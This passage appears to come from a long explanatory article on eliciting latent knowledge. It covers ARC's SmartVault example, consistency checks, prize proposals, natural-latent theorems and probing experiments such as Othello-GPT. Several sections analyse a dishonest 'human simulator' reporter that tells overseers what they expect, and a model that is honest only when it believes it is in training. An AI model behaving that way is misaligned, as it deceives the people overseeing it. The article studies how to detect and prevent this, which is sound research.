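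Christiano and colleagues also describe a statistical check. Suppose some action sequences have a feature X that looks harmless but helps corrupt the camera. Given X, the predictor estimates a 49% chance of tampering and a 1% chance that the vault successfully defends the diamond, so the diamond will look safe about half the time. People don't know what X does and give both tampering and a successful defence a 1% chance, so if they see a safe-looking diamond, they consider the two explanations about equally likely.

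Given X, the human simulator therefore reports a 25% chance of tampering and a 25% chance of a successful defence, but well under a 1% chance of both. If the two were independent, the chance of both would be about 6%. The direct translator reports 49% and 1%, and about 0.5% for both, as expected for independent events. Tampering and defence might be related in a real vault, but the simulator would still make them look more mutually exclusive than the translator does. Training could penalise this pattern.

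If the reporter doesn't know which other scenes people will compare, it may have to keep its answers consistent across exponentially many possibilities. Christiano and colleagues compare this to a result about interactive proofs, in which a checker with limited computing power questions much more powerful provers. A single prover can compute its most convincing reply using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Two provers who can't communicate have to agree in advance on answers that stay consistent whatever each is asked. In general, they can't do this for a false claim even in exponential time. If training had the same effect, telling the truth might take less computation than maintaining a consistent lie.

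Christiano and colleagues suspect that some dishonest story would always pass the consistency checks. If none did, consistency alone would establish the truth, but people also rely on assumptions, such as that a simple model that has worked before will probably keep working. Finding the dishonest story might also take little computation, since the amount depends mostly on what people would notice, and therefore on the size of the human model.

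The dishonest reporter would also need to identify where human expectations are wrong, which seems to require the predictor. But it might find enough of the same errors using a model only slightly larger than the human one. In the report's example, the human model has size N, the intermediate model has size 2N and the predictor has size 10¹² × N. If the computation needed to run a model is proportional to its size, a million runs of the intermediate model take 2 × 10⁶ × N, which is 500,000 times less than one run of the predictor and doesn't increase if the predictor gets larger.

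This argument assumes that the intermediate model can find the errors the checks test for. Checks based on errors that only the full predictor reveals would take more computation to evade. Christiano and colleagues call their argument "very far from watertight" and think it quite possible that some consistency check gives translation a large computational advantage. Another unsolved problem is that an honest translator that corrects systematic errors in the human model can look less consistent to people than a reporter designed to satisfy them. Christiano and colleagues have very little idea whether this would be fatal.

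One prize-winning entry, by Sam Marks, looked for sudden changes in the reporter's answers. A robber might put up the fake screen in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames. The direct translator gives almost the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, while the human simulator's answer abruptly changes from "stolen" to "safe". A training process could penalise large changes in the answers when the predictor's state has changed only slightly. But a predictor that stores its beliefs as sentences can represent a completely different world by adding the word "not", so an honest translator's answers may also change abruptly. The Alignment Research Center hadn't found a definition of continuity that avoided this problem.

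### Other proposals from the prize

Some entrants proposed making honest translation useful for prediction by giving the predictor a helper that reasons well within the human model. If the predictor described the situation honestly in human terms, the helper could do some of the forecasting. A human simulator would gain nothing from this, because it would already have done the same inference to produce its description. However, the helper might be even more useful if the predictor described an invented situation and the helper, in reasoning about it, carried out a calculation the predictor needed. That description would save computation but contain little information about the real world.

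Another proposal was to start with a simple predictor, for which an honest reporter might be the simplest kind, and then update both the predictor and the reporter in small steps. Training would penalise each change to the reporter rather than its total complexity. If the predictor changed only slightly, adjusting the honest reporter might require a smaller change than replacing it with a human simulator. This resembles a common hope among machine-learning researchers that systems trained to be honest early on will stay honest.

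An honest translator would have difficulty if the predictor gradually introduced a completely different way of modelling the world. For example, a predictor for the Game of Life could average forecasts from a model of gliders with forecasts from a model of individual cells, and slowly give the cell model more weight. The translator would need a complete set of definitions for cells as soon as the cell model appeared, even if that model had very little weight. Adding a human simulator for the cell model alone might take less computation, but the reporter would then be honest only about knowledge stored in the glider model.

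Many entries used AI assistants to improve the human labels. In the worst case, the human simulator then has to imitate people who have the best help they could get, including help from AI systems that earlier AI systems had helped to train. The Alignment Research Center acknowledged that such a simulator might be too slow to compete with a translator, or might answer every question correctly. Nobody had shown either, and a proof would also have to show that the extra computation affected the simulator's performance in training.

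Most submissions explored approaches that the organisers had already considered. A proposal could win a prize by overcoming the counterexamples published so far, so winning didn't mean that it had solved ELK.

### Later work on explaining models cheaply

Among the approaches in the original report, Christiano and colleagues were most excited about examining why a reporter's answers were consistent. People expect a diamond that is in the room after ten minutes to be there after eleven. A direct translator's answers could match this expectation because the predictor has one neuron for each of these facts and a strong connection between them. A human simulator's answers would match it because the simulator searches for explanations that people would find consistent. Running the whole model on many inputs could confirm that either reporter's answers are consistent, but the two neurons and their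 connection would explain the translator's consistency much more briefly.

ARC's later work concentrates on explaining how networks behave. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano, who had come back to lead it, describes two bets. The first, which he considers very likely to be right, is that all computational phenomena have good explanations. The second and riskier bet is that explaining a phenomenon isn't much harder than finding it. If so, a search process similar to the one that trains a network could also explain the network with comparable compute. Christiano gives this less than even odds, and puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete at about 10%.

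He is hopeful because mathematicians working by hand have found thousands of surprising phenomena and then reliably explained them. This is fairly weak evidence about large neural networks, because the patterns people find by hand may be the ones they can best explain. But if the bet succeeds, it would help with honesty, because an explanation of why a model's answers are accurate in training could predict when they will stop being accurate, for example if the model tells the truth only when it believes it is in training.

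These explanations wouldn't necessarily put the network's concepts into human terms. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets the goal of understanding a network's outputs better than is possible through random sampling. The explanation of a network could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. According to the paper, an algorithm would read the explanation and estimate the expected value of C(M(x)), where M(x) is the model's output for an input x and C can be a detector for catastrophic outputs. People would therefore still need a detector for the things they cared about. A detector given only the camera footage could miss a stolen diamond, just as a person could.

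The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes how this might reveal rare but unacceptable behaviour even if no sample has shown it. Researchers would identify structure as training adds it to the network's weights, then convert it into advice for an estimating algorithm. *Mechanistic Probability Estimation*, a set of notes on this research, describes a version that learns the advice alongside the network within the same computing budget. This would be close to the original requirement that honest answers add little to the computation needed for training.

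In 2026, a researcher who had returned to ARC gave a more specific estimate in the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a 2025 critique by the former ARC researcher David Matolcsi. For a structured network with a trillion parameters, ARC hopes to find one explanation with roughly a trillion parameters that helps answer typical questions about it. A very specific question that takes n bits to state might need another n bits of advice. Questions about a human concept with a long definition in the network's terms could therefore still need a lot of advice, even if the explanation of the network as a whole was manageable in size.

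The evidence so far comes from much smaller problems. *Low probability estimation*, a summary of a talk by Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), reports experiments on language models with one to four layers. Methods that examined the models' internals beat simple random sampling, but more sophisticated methods that used only inputs and outputs did better still. The researchers then moved to simple layered networks with random weights, and in 2026 ARC launched a public contest to improve its estimates for them. Networks with random weights haven't learned any concepts, so good estimates for them don't show that learned concepts can be explained with little computation.

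Matolcsi's main objection is that an explanation has a limited size, so there must be some way to choose what it covers. An explanation that included only what made the model perform well might leave out a plan to deceive people, because the plan needn't improve performance. The ARC researcher replied that the current aim is to explain all the structure a network has learned, leaving only unstructured details for the estimating algorithm to work out as it gets more computing time. The researcher acknowledged that ARC still has to decide which facts about the outside world to include when a model learns from real data, and said ARC plans to test this once it can explain networks in purely computational settings.

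## Mathematical results on when concepts can be translated

If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, the predictor's concepts stay close to human ones as it improves, and an honest translation stays short. Wentworth's 2021 article on testing the hypothesis divides it into three claims. The first is that, for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system contains all the information that matters far away from it. For example, a gear contains a huge number of atoms, but its angle of rotation is enough to predict what the rest of the gearbox will do. The second claim is that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought, and the third is that many other kinds of learner arrive at approximately the same ones.

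Wentworth tested the claim about small summaries on a randomly connected network of random variables. He found that 3 to 10 numbers, depending on how one counts, captured the relation between distant regions of 110 variables each. This supports the claim in a very simple setting, but it has little bearing on whether people use such summaries, because nobody has concepts for the parts of a random network.

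### From shared concepts to a bounded cost

If all three claims hold, the predictor already has a variable close to each human concept, and the translator only has to specify which one. Picking one item out of N takes log₂ N bits. Suppose the predictor has a billion internal variables and people ask about 10,000 concepts. Locating each concept takes about 30 bits, so the translator needs about 300,000 bits in all. If the predictor grows a thousandfold, to a trillion variables, each concept takes about 40 bits and the translator grows by only a third, to about 400,000 bits. By contrast, the translator's length in the Game of Life example grew in proportion to the number of cells in each pattern.

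This calculation also works only if the shared concepts are clearly separate from one another. Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions: Key Claims, Theorems, and Critiques*, treat this as a separate claim. A learner could describe a gear by its rotation speed ω and its temperature T, or by a blend such as ω^α × T^β, where α and β can take any values. If learners chose freely among the blends, the translator would have to specify α and β for every concept. Wentworth expects little of this, because people can learn a word's meaning from a handful of examples, which would be hard to explain if the possible meanings varied continuously.

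Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (2020) gives a numerical estimate for part of the hypothesis. A simulation of every molecule in a forest contains all the information about trees, but someone would still have to specify which molecules make up a tree. Neural networks trained for prediction often represent trees much more simply, for example with a single neuron that responds to them. Wentworth argues that this happens because a system with limited capacity can't pass every detail from one part of its computation to another, so it passes on summaries of whatever matters far away.

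In August 2020 he gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for predictive power would end up with a simple representation of human values. He gave a 10–20% chance that, if this happened, later training on data about what people want would produce an aligned AI. The main failure he expected was a system that only appears to do what people want. He put the chance of the whole route working at about 10%. In a discussion that began in December 2021, he said the 70% had covered both the hypothesis and the claim that the things people care about are natural abstractions, and he raised it to at least 85%. He was less sure about human values themselves, which differ widely between cultures.

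These are one researcher's judgements, and the reasoning behind them is less reassuring for larger systems. If systems rely on summaries because their capacity is limited, a system with more capacity needs them less. Wentworth expects that people could learn most of an AI's unfamiliar concepts, but he makes an exception for hardware large enough to work with concepts too big for a human brain. Translation could therefore stay easy over a long range of capability and become harder later.

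### A theorem about two models

Wentworth and Lorell look for conditions under which a translation must exist, whatever the other model looks like inside. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who each have a model of two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. The agents agree on every prediction about these parts:

P(X₁, X₂ | Alice's model) = P(X₁, X₂ | Bob's model)

Two agents that make the same predictions can use completely different latent variables, the unobserved quantities each model uses to explain the observations. In an example from *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, Alice and Bob both predict the same long list of numbers. Alice thinks of them as rolls of a biased die, while Bob uses a big neural network with messy internals.

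The theorem relies on two conditions. A latent variable Λ satisfies mediation if X₁ and X₂ are independent once its value is known:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

The die's bias satisfies this, because the first hundred rolls help to predict the next hundred only through what they reveal about the bias. A latent variable satisfies redundancy if either part of the world is enough to work it out:

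Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

The bias satisfies this approximately, since either set of a hundred rolls gives a reasonable estimate of it. A natural latent is a variable that meets both conditions. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is another approximate example. Any sizeable chunk of the gas gives nearly the same reading, and once the temperature is known, the positions of the molecules in one chunk give almost no information about those in a distant chunk.

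Wentworth and Lorell prove that a variable satisfying mediation always determines a variable satisfying redundancy. Suppose Bob's variable Λ_B mediates between X₁ and X₂, meaning that they are independent once Λ_B is fixed. Suppose also that Alice's variable Λ_A is redundant across them, meaning that it can be computed from either one alone, as f₁(X₁) or f₂(X₂). When Λ_B is fixed, f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent because X₁ and X₂ are. But they are also always equal, since both are Λ_A, and independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies. Each value of Λ_B therefore fixes the value of Λ_A, so Λ_A is a function of Λ_B.

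To apply this to translation, let Alice be a person and Bob the predictor. If Alice's concept is redundant across two parts of the world, it is a function of any internal variables that fully account for how the predictor relates those parts. In the die example, suppose Alice finds that the two sets of rolls are independent given a certain group of activations. She then knows that those activations encode the bias, perhaps along with other things, without having examined how the network works. If the activations are also redundant, the bias and the activations are functions of each other.

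Redundancy is also necessary if the guarantee has to cover every model Bob might have. Bob could use X₁ as his latent variable, since X₁ and X₂ are trivially independent once X₁ is known. Alice's concept would then have to be a function of X₁. He could also use X₂, so the concept would have to be a function of X₂ as well. A concept that isn't redundant might still be present in a particular predictor, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

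### How errors carry over

Few real concepts meet the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell prove a version with errors. H(A | B) is the average number of bits of uncertainty left about A once B is known, and I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) is the number of bits that X₁ and X₂ still share once Λ is known. The bound is

H(Λ_A | Λ_B) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ_B) + H(Λ_A | X₁) + H(Λ_A | X₂)

If the mediation error is at most ε_med and each redundancy error is at most ε_red, Alice's variable has at most ε_med + 2ε_red bits of uncertainty given Bob's.

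In one worked example, Carol flips a coin 1,000 times and notes the median result, which is in effect whether heads or tails came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips. Before flipping, she considers every value of the coin's bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. The flips are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates between the two batches with no error. The redundant variable is the majority result from the first batch, which that batch determines exactly. Given only the second batch, the average uncertainty about this result is 0.058 bits.

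This is small because the two batches are likely to disagree only if the coin is nearly fair. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, and roughly 6% of the possible biases are that close to one half. For those coins the majority result is nearly 50/50, so its uncertainty is about one bit, and the average over all biases is about 0.06 bits. The theorem then limits the uncertainty about the majority result, given the bias, to 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Since one of the two redundancy errors is zero here, counting them separately lowers the limit to 0.058 bits.

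Someone who models the coin's bias can therefore translate it into the majority result almost perfectly. The majority result is redundant but doesn't mediate, so it can't be translated back into the bias. A majority of heads is compatible with any bias from about one half to one.

A finer concept would keep more of the information. The table extends the example to the share of heads in the first batch, rounded to the nearest tenth or twentieth. The figures are approximate and in bits, and the two batches share about 3.9 bits in total.

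| Alice's concept | Information it holds | Uncertainty given the second batch | Shared information it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority result | 1.0 | 0.06 | 2.9 |
| Share of heads to the nearest tenth | 3.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Share of heads to the nearest twentieth | 4.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

The bound on translating Bob's model into Alice's terms depends only on the redundancy error of her concept, so her coarsest concept translates with the least loss. This favours honest translation, since people usually ask whether the diamond is in the room and rarely ask for its coordinates. Translating in both directions also requires a small mediation error, and here reducing one error increases the other. Larger batches don't remove this tradeoff, because with four times as many flips, Alice can round twice as finely, but the errors stay about the same in bits.

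No finite number of coin flips determines a coin's bias exactly. An earlier version of the theory used a weaker form of redundancy, in which each part of the world only has to give nearly as good an estimate of the variable as both parts together. Wentworth and Lorell thought they had proved that whenever a variable meets this weaker condition, there is also one that approximately meets the stricter condition. They later found a fatal flaw in the proof, and the problem is still open.

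The choice of parts affects the errors too. If each of a thousand die rolls counts as a separate observable, a single roll gives very little information about the bias, and the proven error bound grows with the number of observables. Treating the rolls as two batches of 500 gives a much better result. Some pairs of observables have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if some quantity always takes the same value in both parts and accounts for everything they have in common.

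### What the guarantee leaves open

The theorem shows that a translating function exists but does not limit its length. Suppose Alice's concept and Bob's variable each have 2²⁰ possible values, about a million, matched one to one. Each variable determines the other, so the uncertainty is zero in both directions. If Bob's values follow the same order as Alice's, a line of code can translate them. If the matching is random, the translator needs a table of about 19 million bits.

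There is also no limit on how much computation a translation may take. Chan and colleagues give the example of a one-way permutation, a function f that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Every output comes from exactly one input, so f(X) contains all the information in X, but a translator that had to recover X from f(X) would never finish in practice. This is an extreme case, since a predictor has little reason to store its knowledge this way, but it shows that measuring shared information can't establish that translation takes little computation. Wentworth agreed with the criticism in 2023 and said he was mainly working on how systems represent abstractions. The 2025 theorem is still stated only in terms of information.

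Applying the theorem to the SmartVault raises another problem. The raw observations always satisfy mediation, so a predictor that only stores the first part of the footage has a suitable latent variable. The translating function may then have to do all the inference from the footage to the concept, as a human simulator does. If people can see either part of the world and draw the right conclusion from it, the human simulator and the direct translator give the same answer. The guarantee is therefore least useful for the questions that make honest reporting difficult, unless the redundant evidence is somewhere people don't look or is too hard for them to interpret.

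Agreement on predictions is also a stronger assumption than it may seem. Suppose a thief has hacked the camera and a guard is about to open the case. A person who has watched the footage gives a 99% chance that the guard will find a diamond, while the predictor gives 1%. The two models disagree about this observable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

*Why Care About Natural Latents?* and the discussion of it make clear that two agents may learn from different sources and disagree about the rest of the world, as long as they agree about the two parts in question. People could therefore find the internal variable that stands for the diamond by using ordinary scenes, in which they and the predictor expect the same things. But the theorem doesn't cover whether that variable keeps its meaning in scenes with a hacked camera, so people would have to assume that it does.

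Wentworth and Lorell regard natural latents as a foundation for later work and offer two intuitive reasons why learners might use them. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates between two parts of the world, so a system with limited bandwidth has reason to compute it. It is also the largest variable that can be computed from either part alone, which makes it useful to a system that can't rely on any single input. Neither argument proves that training will find such a variable, and whether trained networks do converge is an empirical question. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* adds that everyday concepts such as cars and trees probably require more complicated structures built from several latent variables with different conditions.

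### Whether the concepts are natural

Chan and colleagues were responding to earlier results, the best known of which is the telephone theorem. It concerns a message passed through a long chain of variables. Information about the start of the chain can only stay the same or decrease at each link, so the amount eventually levels off, and what remains is then passed on almost perfectly. Wentworth proposed this remaining information as a candidate for what people call an abstraction.

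The critics objected that the theorem describes an infinitely long chain, while useful concepts capture information that matters at intermediate distances. For example, the speed of a gear matters to someone a few feet away, but noise makes it undetectable from another galaxy. The 2025 theorem largely avoids this objection because it applies to two finite parts of the world and includes error terms.

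They also object that all these definitions depend on how one divides the world into variables, and this objection still applies. Suppose two particles on a line are always on the same side of zero. If the variables are the two particles' positions, the side is redundant, because either position determines it. A physicist could instead describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles. Then only the centre of mass determines the side, so the redundancy is gone, though the particles haven't changed.

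Wentworth replied that the local structure of the universe provides a strongly preferred division, into patches of space and time. Jenner wasn't persuaded, since a centre of mass is a reasonable variable for a physicist to use. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem handles the problem by assuming that Alice and Bob agree on how to divide the observations into X₁ and X₂. This seems a mild requirement for people and a predictor that share a camera feed, because they can split the footage by time or by region of the image.

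*Abstractions are not Natural* raises a different difficulty by comparing two systems that have the same goals and freedom to explore, and differ only in that one has a colour camera and the other a black-and-white one. If only the first develops a concept of blue, few people would count this against the natural abstraction hypothesis, because the systems have had different observations. But if differences in observation excuse every failure to converge, it is hard to say what would refute the hypothesis. The hypothesis is also then less useful for translation, since an advanced predictor may well receive data from sensors whose output people never see.

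Wentworth holds that the environment supplies a roughly fixed stock of abstractions, and each learner acquires the ones it encounters. People from a tropical island may have no concept of snow, but they would recognise it as a distinct thing soon after seeing it. A reader of his 2021 article raised a harder case. Traditional Pacific navigators track a voyage by imagining a third island off the route and following how its position shifts against the stars. Western anthropologists had trouble understanding this, and some thought the third island was a refuge for emergencies, although it may not exist. The navigators found bird's-eye maps extremely hard to follow.

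Both groups were human and observed the same sea and stars, but their different tools had given them different concepts, and translating between those concepts took considerable effort. The translation eventually succeeded, which fits Wentworth's view that people can learn unfamiliar abstractions. But saying that people can learn a concept with effort is a much weaker claim than saying they already share it, and translation would be as easy as looking up a variable only if the concepts were already shared.

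*Natural abstractions*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers work on these questions. Besides natural latents, the entry lists Sam Eisenstat's *Condensation: a theory of concepts*, which Abram Demski has written about, and work by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues on causality between different levels of abstraction.

### Why a translator needs a limit

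Translation would be too easy if the only requirement were that some map from a network's states to human concepts exists. Consider a network that receives two bits, a and b, and stores them. It has four states, one for each input. An observer who may choose any map can claim that the network has worked out whether the bits differ, by reading 01 and 10 as "yes" and the other two states as "no". Another observer can choose a different map and claim that the network has worked out whether both bits are 1. Each map gives the right answer for every input, but the map computes that answer from the bits the network stored.

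The same trick works for any network that gives each input a different internal state, because anything one can compute from the input is then also a function of that state. A stricter test, causal abstraction, also requires that when researchers change the network's internal state, its behaviour changes as the proposed algorithm predicts. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter et al., 2025) shows that if the map is unrestricted, then under fairly mild assumptions almost any network passes even this test for almost any algorithm.

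A similar result in logic is that any consistent first-order theory that allows infinitely many objects is true of the whole numbers if we can freely choose what its words refer to. A theory of diamonds and robberies could in this sense be "true" of arithmetic, but arithmetic wouldn't therefore contain knowledge about robberies, because the interpretation supplies all the content. A reporter that can use any function of the predictor's state has the same freedom, so its answers can look sensible without revealing anything the predictor has worked out.

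A common restriction allows only linear maps, which multiply each of the network's activations by a weight, add up the results and compare the total with a threshold. A linear map can't compute whether the two stored bits differ. Such a map would have weights v and w and a constant c, and would output "yes" when the weighted sum plus c was above zero. For the inputs 10 and 01 it would need v + c > 0 and w + c > 0, so v + w + 2c > 0. For 00 and 11 it would need c ≤ 0 and v + w + c ≤ 0, so v + w + 2c ≤ 0, which contradicts the first result. If a linear map succeeds on another network, that network has probably already computed part of the answer.

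Even a linear map can fit the training labels without translating the concept. If a layer has 4,096 activations, a linear map with a constant can match any set of yes-or-no labels on up to 4,097 examples, unless the examples are arranged in a special way, such as three on one line. Fitting a few thousand training examples is therefore no evidence of a translation, and researchers have to test the map on new ones. The comparison in bits leads to the same conclusion. A map hasn't explained the labels if it takes more bits than they do, and at 16 bits per weight this one takes about 65,000 bits, while 4,097 labels carry at most 4,097.

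A linear translator would be short relative to the predictor. At about 65,000 bits each, 10,000 human concepts would take about 656 million bits, or 0.004% of a predictor with a trillion 16-bit parameters. The number of weights per concept grows in proportion to the width of the layer, while the number of parameters in a fully connected layer grows with the square of its width, so as the network got wider, the translator would get longer but its share would shrink. If a human simulator took a fixed 10⁹ bits, as in the earlier illustration, it would be shorter than the linear translator once the layer had more than about 6,250 activations. A translator that only specified the right variable for each concept would stay far below 10⁹ bits.

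Choosing a limit is difficult without knowing how the predictor represents the world. A limit that is too loose lets the translator make up a meaning for any internal state, and one that is too tight rules out an honest translation that happens to be long or non-linear, the case that worries Christiano and colleagues most. If the natural abstraction hypothesis holds, the honest translation is simple and a strict limit would do no harm. Without that assumption, a failed search under a strict limit could mean either that the predictor lacks the concept or that it represents the concept in a complicated way.

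Perfectly shared concepts would not ensure honest answers. The direct translator would have nothing to translate and could simply read out whether the diamond is in the vault, but it would still disagree with every label that people got wrong. A penalty on length or running time would favour it, since it would have almost nothing to compute, but the penalty would have to be large enough to outweigh those disagreements.

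## Experiments on small networks whose world is fully known

In a board game or a simulated solar system, researchers know the true state of the world at every step. They can therefore train a translator on correct labels and measure what it needs, without the labelling errors that favour a human simulator. These experiments show how hard it is to extract a human concept from a network that predicts well, but they can't show which reporter ordinary training would select.

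The usual tool is a probe, a small model that predicts a chosen quantity from a network's internal activations. Researchers leave the network unchanged, record its activations on many inputs and train the probe to predict the correct label from them. A linear probe computes only a weighted sum of the activations for each possible answer, while a nonlinear probe has one or more extra layers and can do more of the computation itself.

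### Turning a probe's effort into bits

Accuracy measures how often a probe is right, but not how much it had to learn. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, show how much accuracy can mislead, using a test devised by John Hewitt and Percy Liang. They probe the language model ELMo for parts of speech, such as noun and verb. For comparison, they also assign each word a random tag that stays the same wherever the word appears. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so the probe has to memorise them. On ELMo's lowest layer, which represents each word without its context, the probe was right 93.7% of the time on the real tags and 96.3% on the random ones. Accuracy alone would suggest that ELMo represents the random tags better than grammar.

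Voita and Titov instead count the bits needed to send all the labels to someone who already has the activations. The sender and receiver agree on a type of probe and a way of training it. The sender transmits the first t₁ labels without a model, which takes log₂ K bits each if there are K possible labels. Both sides then train the same probe on those labels, and the sender uses its predictions to compress the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far, compress another block, and continue until all S blocks have gone through. The total, called the online code length, is

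L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their activations), summed over i = 1 to S − 1

where pᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on the first tᵢ labels gives to the correct labels in the next block. A label costs one bit if the probe gives it a 50% probability, and about 0.1 bits at 93%. The code is short if the probe starts making good predictions after seeing only a few labels.

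The figures below are invented. They compare two yes-or-no concepts, each with 1,600 labels.

| Labels sent | Labels used to train the probe | Bits for concept A | Bits for concept B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 30 | 90 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 40 | 160 |
| 401–800 | 400 | 40 | 200 |
| 801–1,600 | 800 | 80 | 80 |
| Total | | 290 | 630 |

By the last block, both probes need only 0.1 bits per label, so their final accuracy could be the same. But concept B takes more than twice as many bits in total because its probe needs more examples. Voita and Titov estimate how many bits the probe itself takes by subtracting from the total the bits the labels would take if the receiver already had the fully trained probe. If that is 0.1 bits per label, or 160 bits, the probe takes 130 bits for A and 470 for B.

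Encoding the real tags from ELMo's lowest layer took 173 kilobits and encoding the random tags took 302, although the probe was more accurate on the random ones. One layer up, the figures were 96 and 515. Voita and Titov repeated the lowest-layer comparison with ten probe settings. Ranking by accuracy gave the wrong order in eight of them, while ranking by code length gave the right order in all ten.

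They also calculated the length by counting the probe's weights directly and removing neurons it didn't need, which gave similar results. The probe started with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons each. It kept 33 neurons in the first layer and 49 in the second for the real tags, but 214 and 137 for the random ones. Concepts that needed few labels also needed only a small probe, so in these tests description length and the amount of labelled data led to the same conclusions about translation cost.

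Both lengths depend on the kind of probe allowed. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defines the relevant length as that of the shortest code achievable with models from a given class. Using a different class, or different labels for the same facts, can give a very different length.

### Othello-GPT and the network's own variables

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move flips any of the opponent's discs that it traps in a line between two of the player's own. For *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, the type of network used for language models, on 20 million random legal games. The network, Othello-GPT, received only lists of moves, without the board or the rules. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal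 0.01% of the time. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another network only on games that began with three of the four possible opening moves. Its predictions were illegal 0.02% of the time.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20.4% of squares, not much better than the 26.7% error when probing an untrained network. A probe with one hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7%. They concluded that if the network represented the board, it didn't do so in a simple linear form.

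*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the concern that the nonlinear probe in this experiment might have worked out the board by itself. However, the same kind of probe was wrong on more than 25% of squares when it read an untrained network, so it could not easily compute the board from whatever traces of the moves were left there. Li and colleagues also changed the trained network's activations until the probe read a different board. The network then tended to predict moves that were legal on the altered board, which suggests that it was using the information the probe had found.

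Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that Othello-GPT records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than the variables Li and colleagues had looked for. With these labels, a linear probe could recover the board state. The table gives each probe's accuracy at its best layer.

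| Labels | Probe | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | Linear | 75.0% |
| Black, white, empty | Nonlinear | 98.7% |
| Mine, yours, empty | Linear | 99.6% |

A disc is black if it is "mine" and black is about to move, or "yours" and white is about to move. If "mine" and black's turn are each +1, and "yours" and white's turn are each −1, their product is +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one. A weighted sum can't compute this product, just as it can't compute whether two stored bits differ. But people know whose turn it is, so a translator can read "mine" and "yours" with a linear probe and swap the colours on every other move, as long as nobody passes. The probe has 512 weights for each of three answers on each of 64 squares, or 98,304 weights. The swapping rule adds only a few bits.

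Nanda and colleagues confirmed that the network used these variables. They added a probe's direction to the activations, which should turn a disc from "yours" to "mine", and counted the legal moves on the altered board that the network missed and the illegal ones it predicted. The network made 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 without this edit. The earlier editing method, which needed several rounds of adjustment, gave 0.12.

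The labels also affect how much data a probe needs. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained new probes on about 4,700 positions per square, fewer than the original studies used. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" still reached 99%, while the nonlinear probe for black and white reached only 89%. Garg didn't convert this difference into a code length, but it is what we would expect if the wrong labels made the concept harder to learn.

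Garg also measured how much of the board one can predict without the network. A baseline that used who had placed each disc but ignored flips was right 80% of the time. The linear probe for black and white was right only 74% of the time, so its accuracy is no evidence that the network computes flips. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" had an error rate 92% lower than that of a similar baseline.

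A measured cost is an upper limit on the true cost of translation. A low figure is informative because it comes from a translator that works, but a high figure could mean either that the concept is complicated in the network's terms or that researchers haven't found the right terms, as with Othello-GPT in 2022. Even the linear probe may be longer than necessary. It stores a separate direction for each of the 192 combinations of square and answer, but *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) finds that these directions share structure. A translator might instead store squares and colours separately, with a rule for combining them.

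### Later tests of the Othello result

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) used about 133,000 championship games and 24 million synthetic ones, and also concluded that language models trained on Othello learn the game's structure instead of merely memorising patterns. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) cites it as evidence that the finding holds across network designs. Its own experiments change the rules. In one variant, a move flips only the two outermost discs in a trapped line. In another, it removes trapped discs from the board. Linear probes for "mine" and "yours" could recover the board state in every version of the game.

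Chawla and colleagues also trained a network on both ordinary Othello and a version with the same rules but scrambled names for the squares. The probe directions for the two versions seemed unrelated, with an average similarity of 0.03 on a scale where 1 means identical. After they rotated one set to line up with the other, the similarity was 0.98. A rotation in 512 dimensions is flexible enough to give even random directions a similarity of 0.68, so they also tested whether the rotation worked as a translation. They fed the network ordinary games and applied a single rotation to its activations partway through. The network then predicted the corresponding moves in the scrambled version almost perfectly, unless they applied the rotation at the last layer.

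Specifying this rotation takes about 131,000 numbers, more than the linear probe for the whole board. But the rotation translates the entire internal state at once, so that number doesn't depend on how many concepts people ask about. This is encouraging for keeping translations short, although the two versions differed only in the names of the squares, and a single network had learned both.

### An unfamiliar method with a short explanation

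The variables in Othello-GPT are easy for people to understand once they know what to look for, but networks trained on modular addition use a method few people would think of. Modular addition is the arithmetic of a clock, where 9 + 5 gives 2 because the total wraps around after 12. In 2023, Nanda and different colleagues worked out how a small transformer does this with the numbers 0 to 112.

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) sets out the method. The network converts each number into an angle and represents it by its cosine and sine. To add a and b, it combines them using standard trigonometric identities:

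cos(ωa + ωb) = cos(ωa) cos(ωb) − sin(ωa) sin(ωb)

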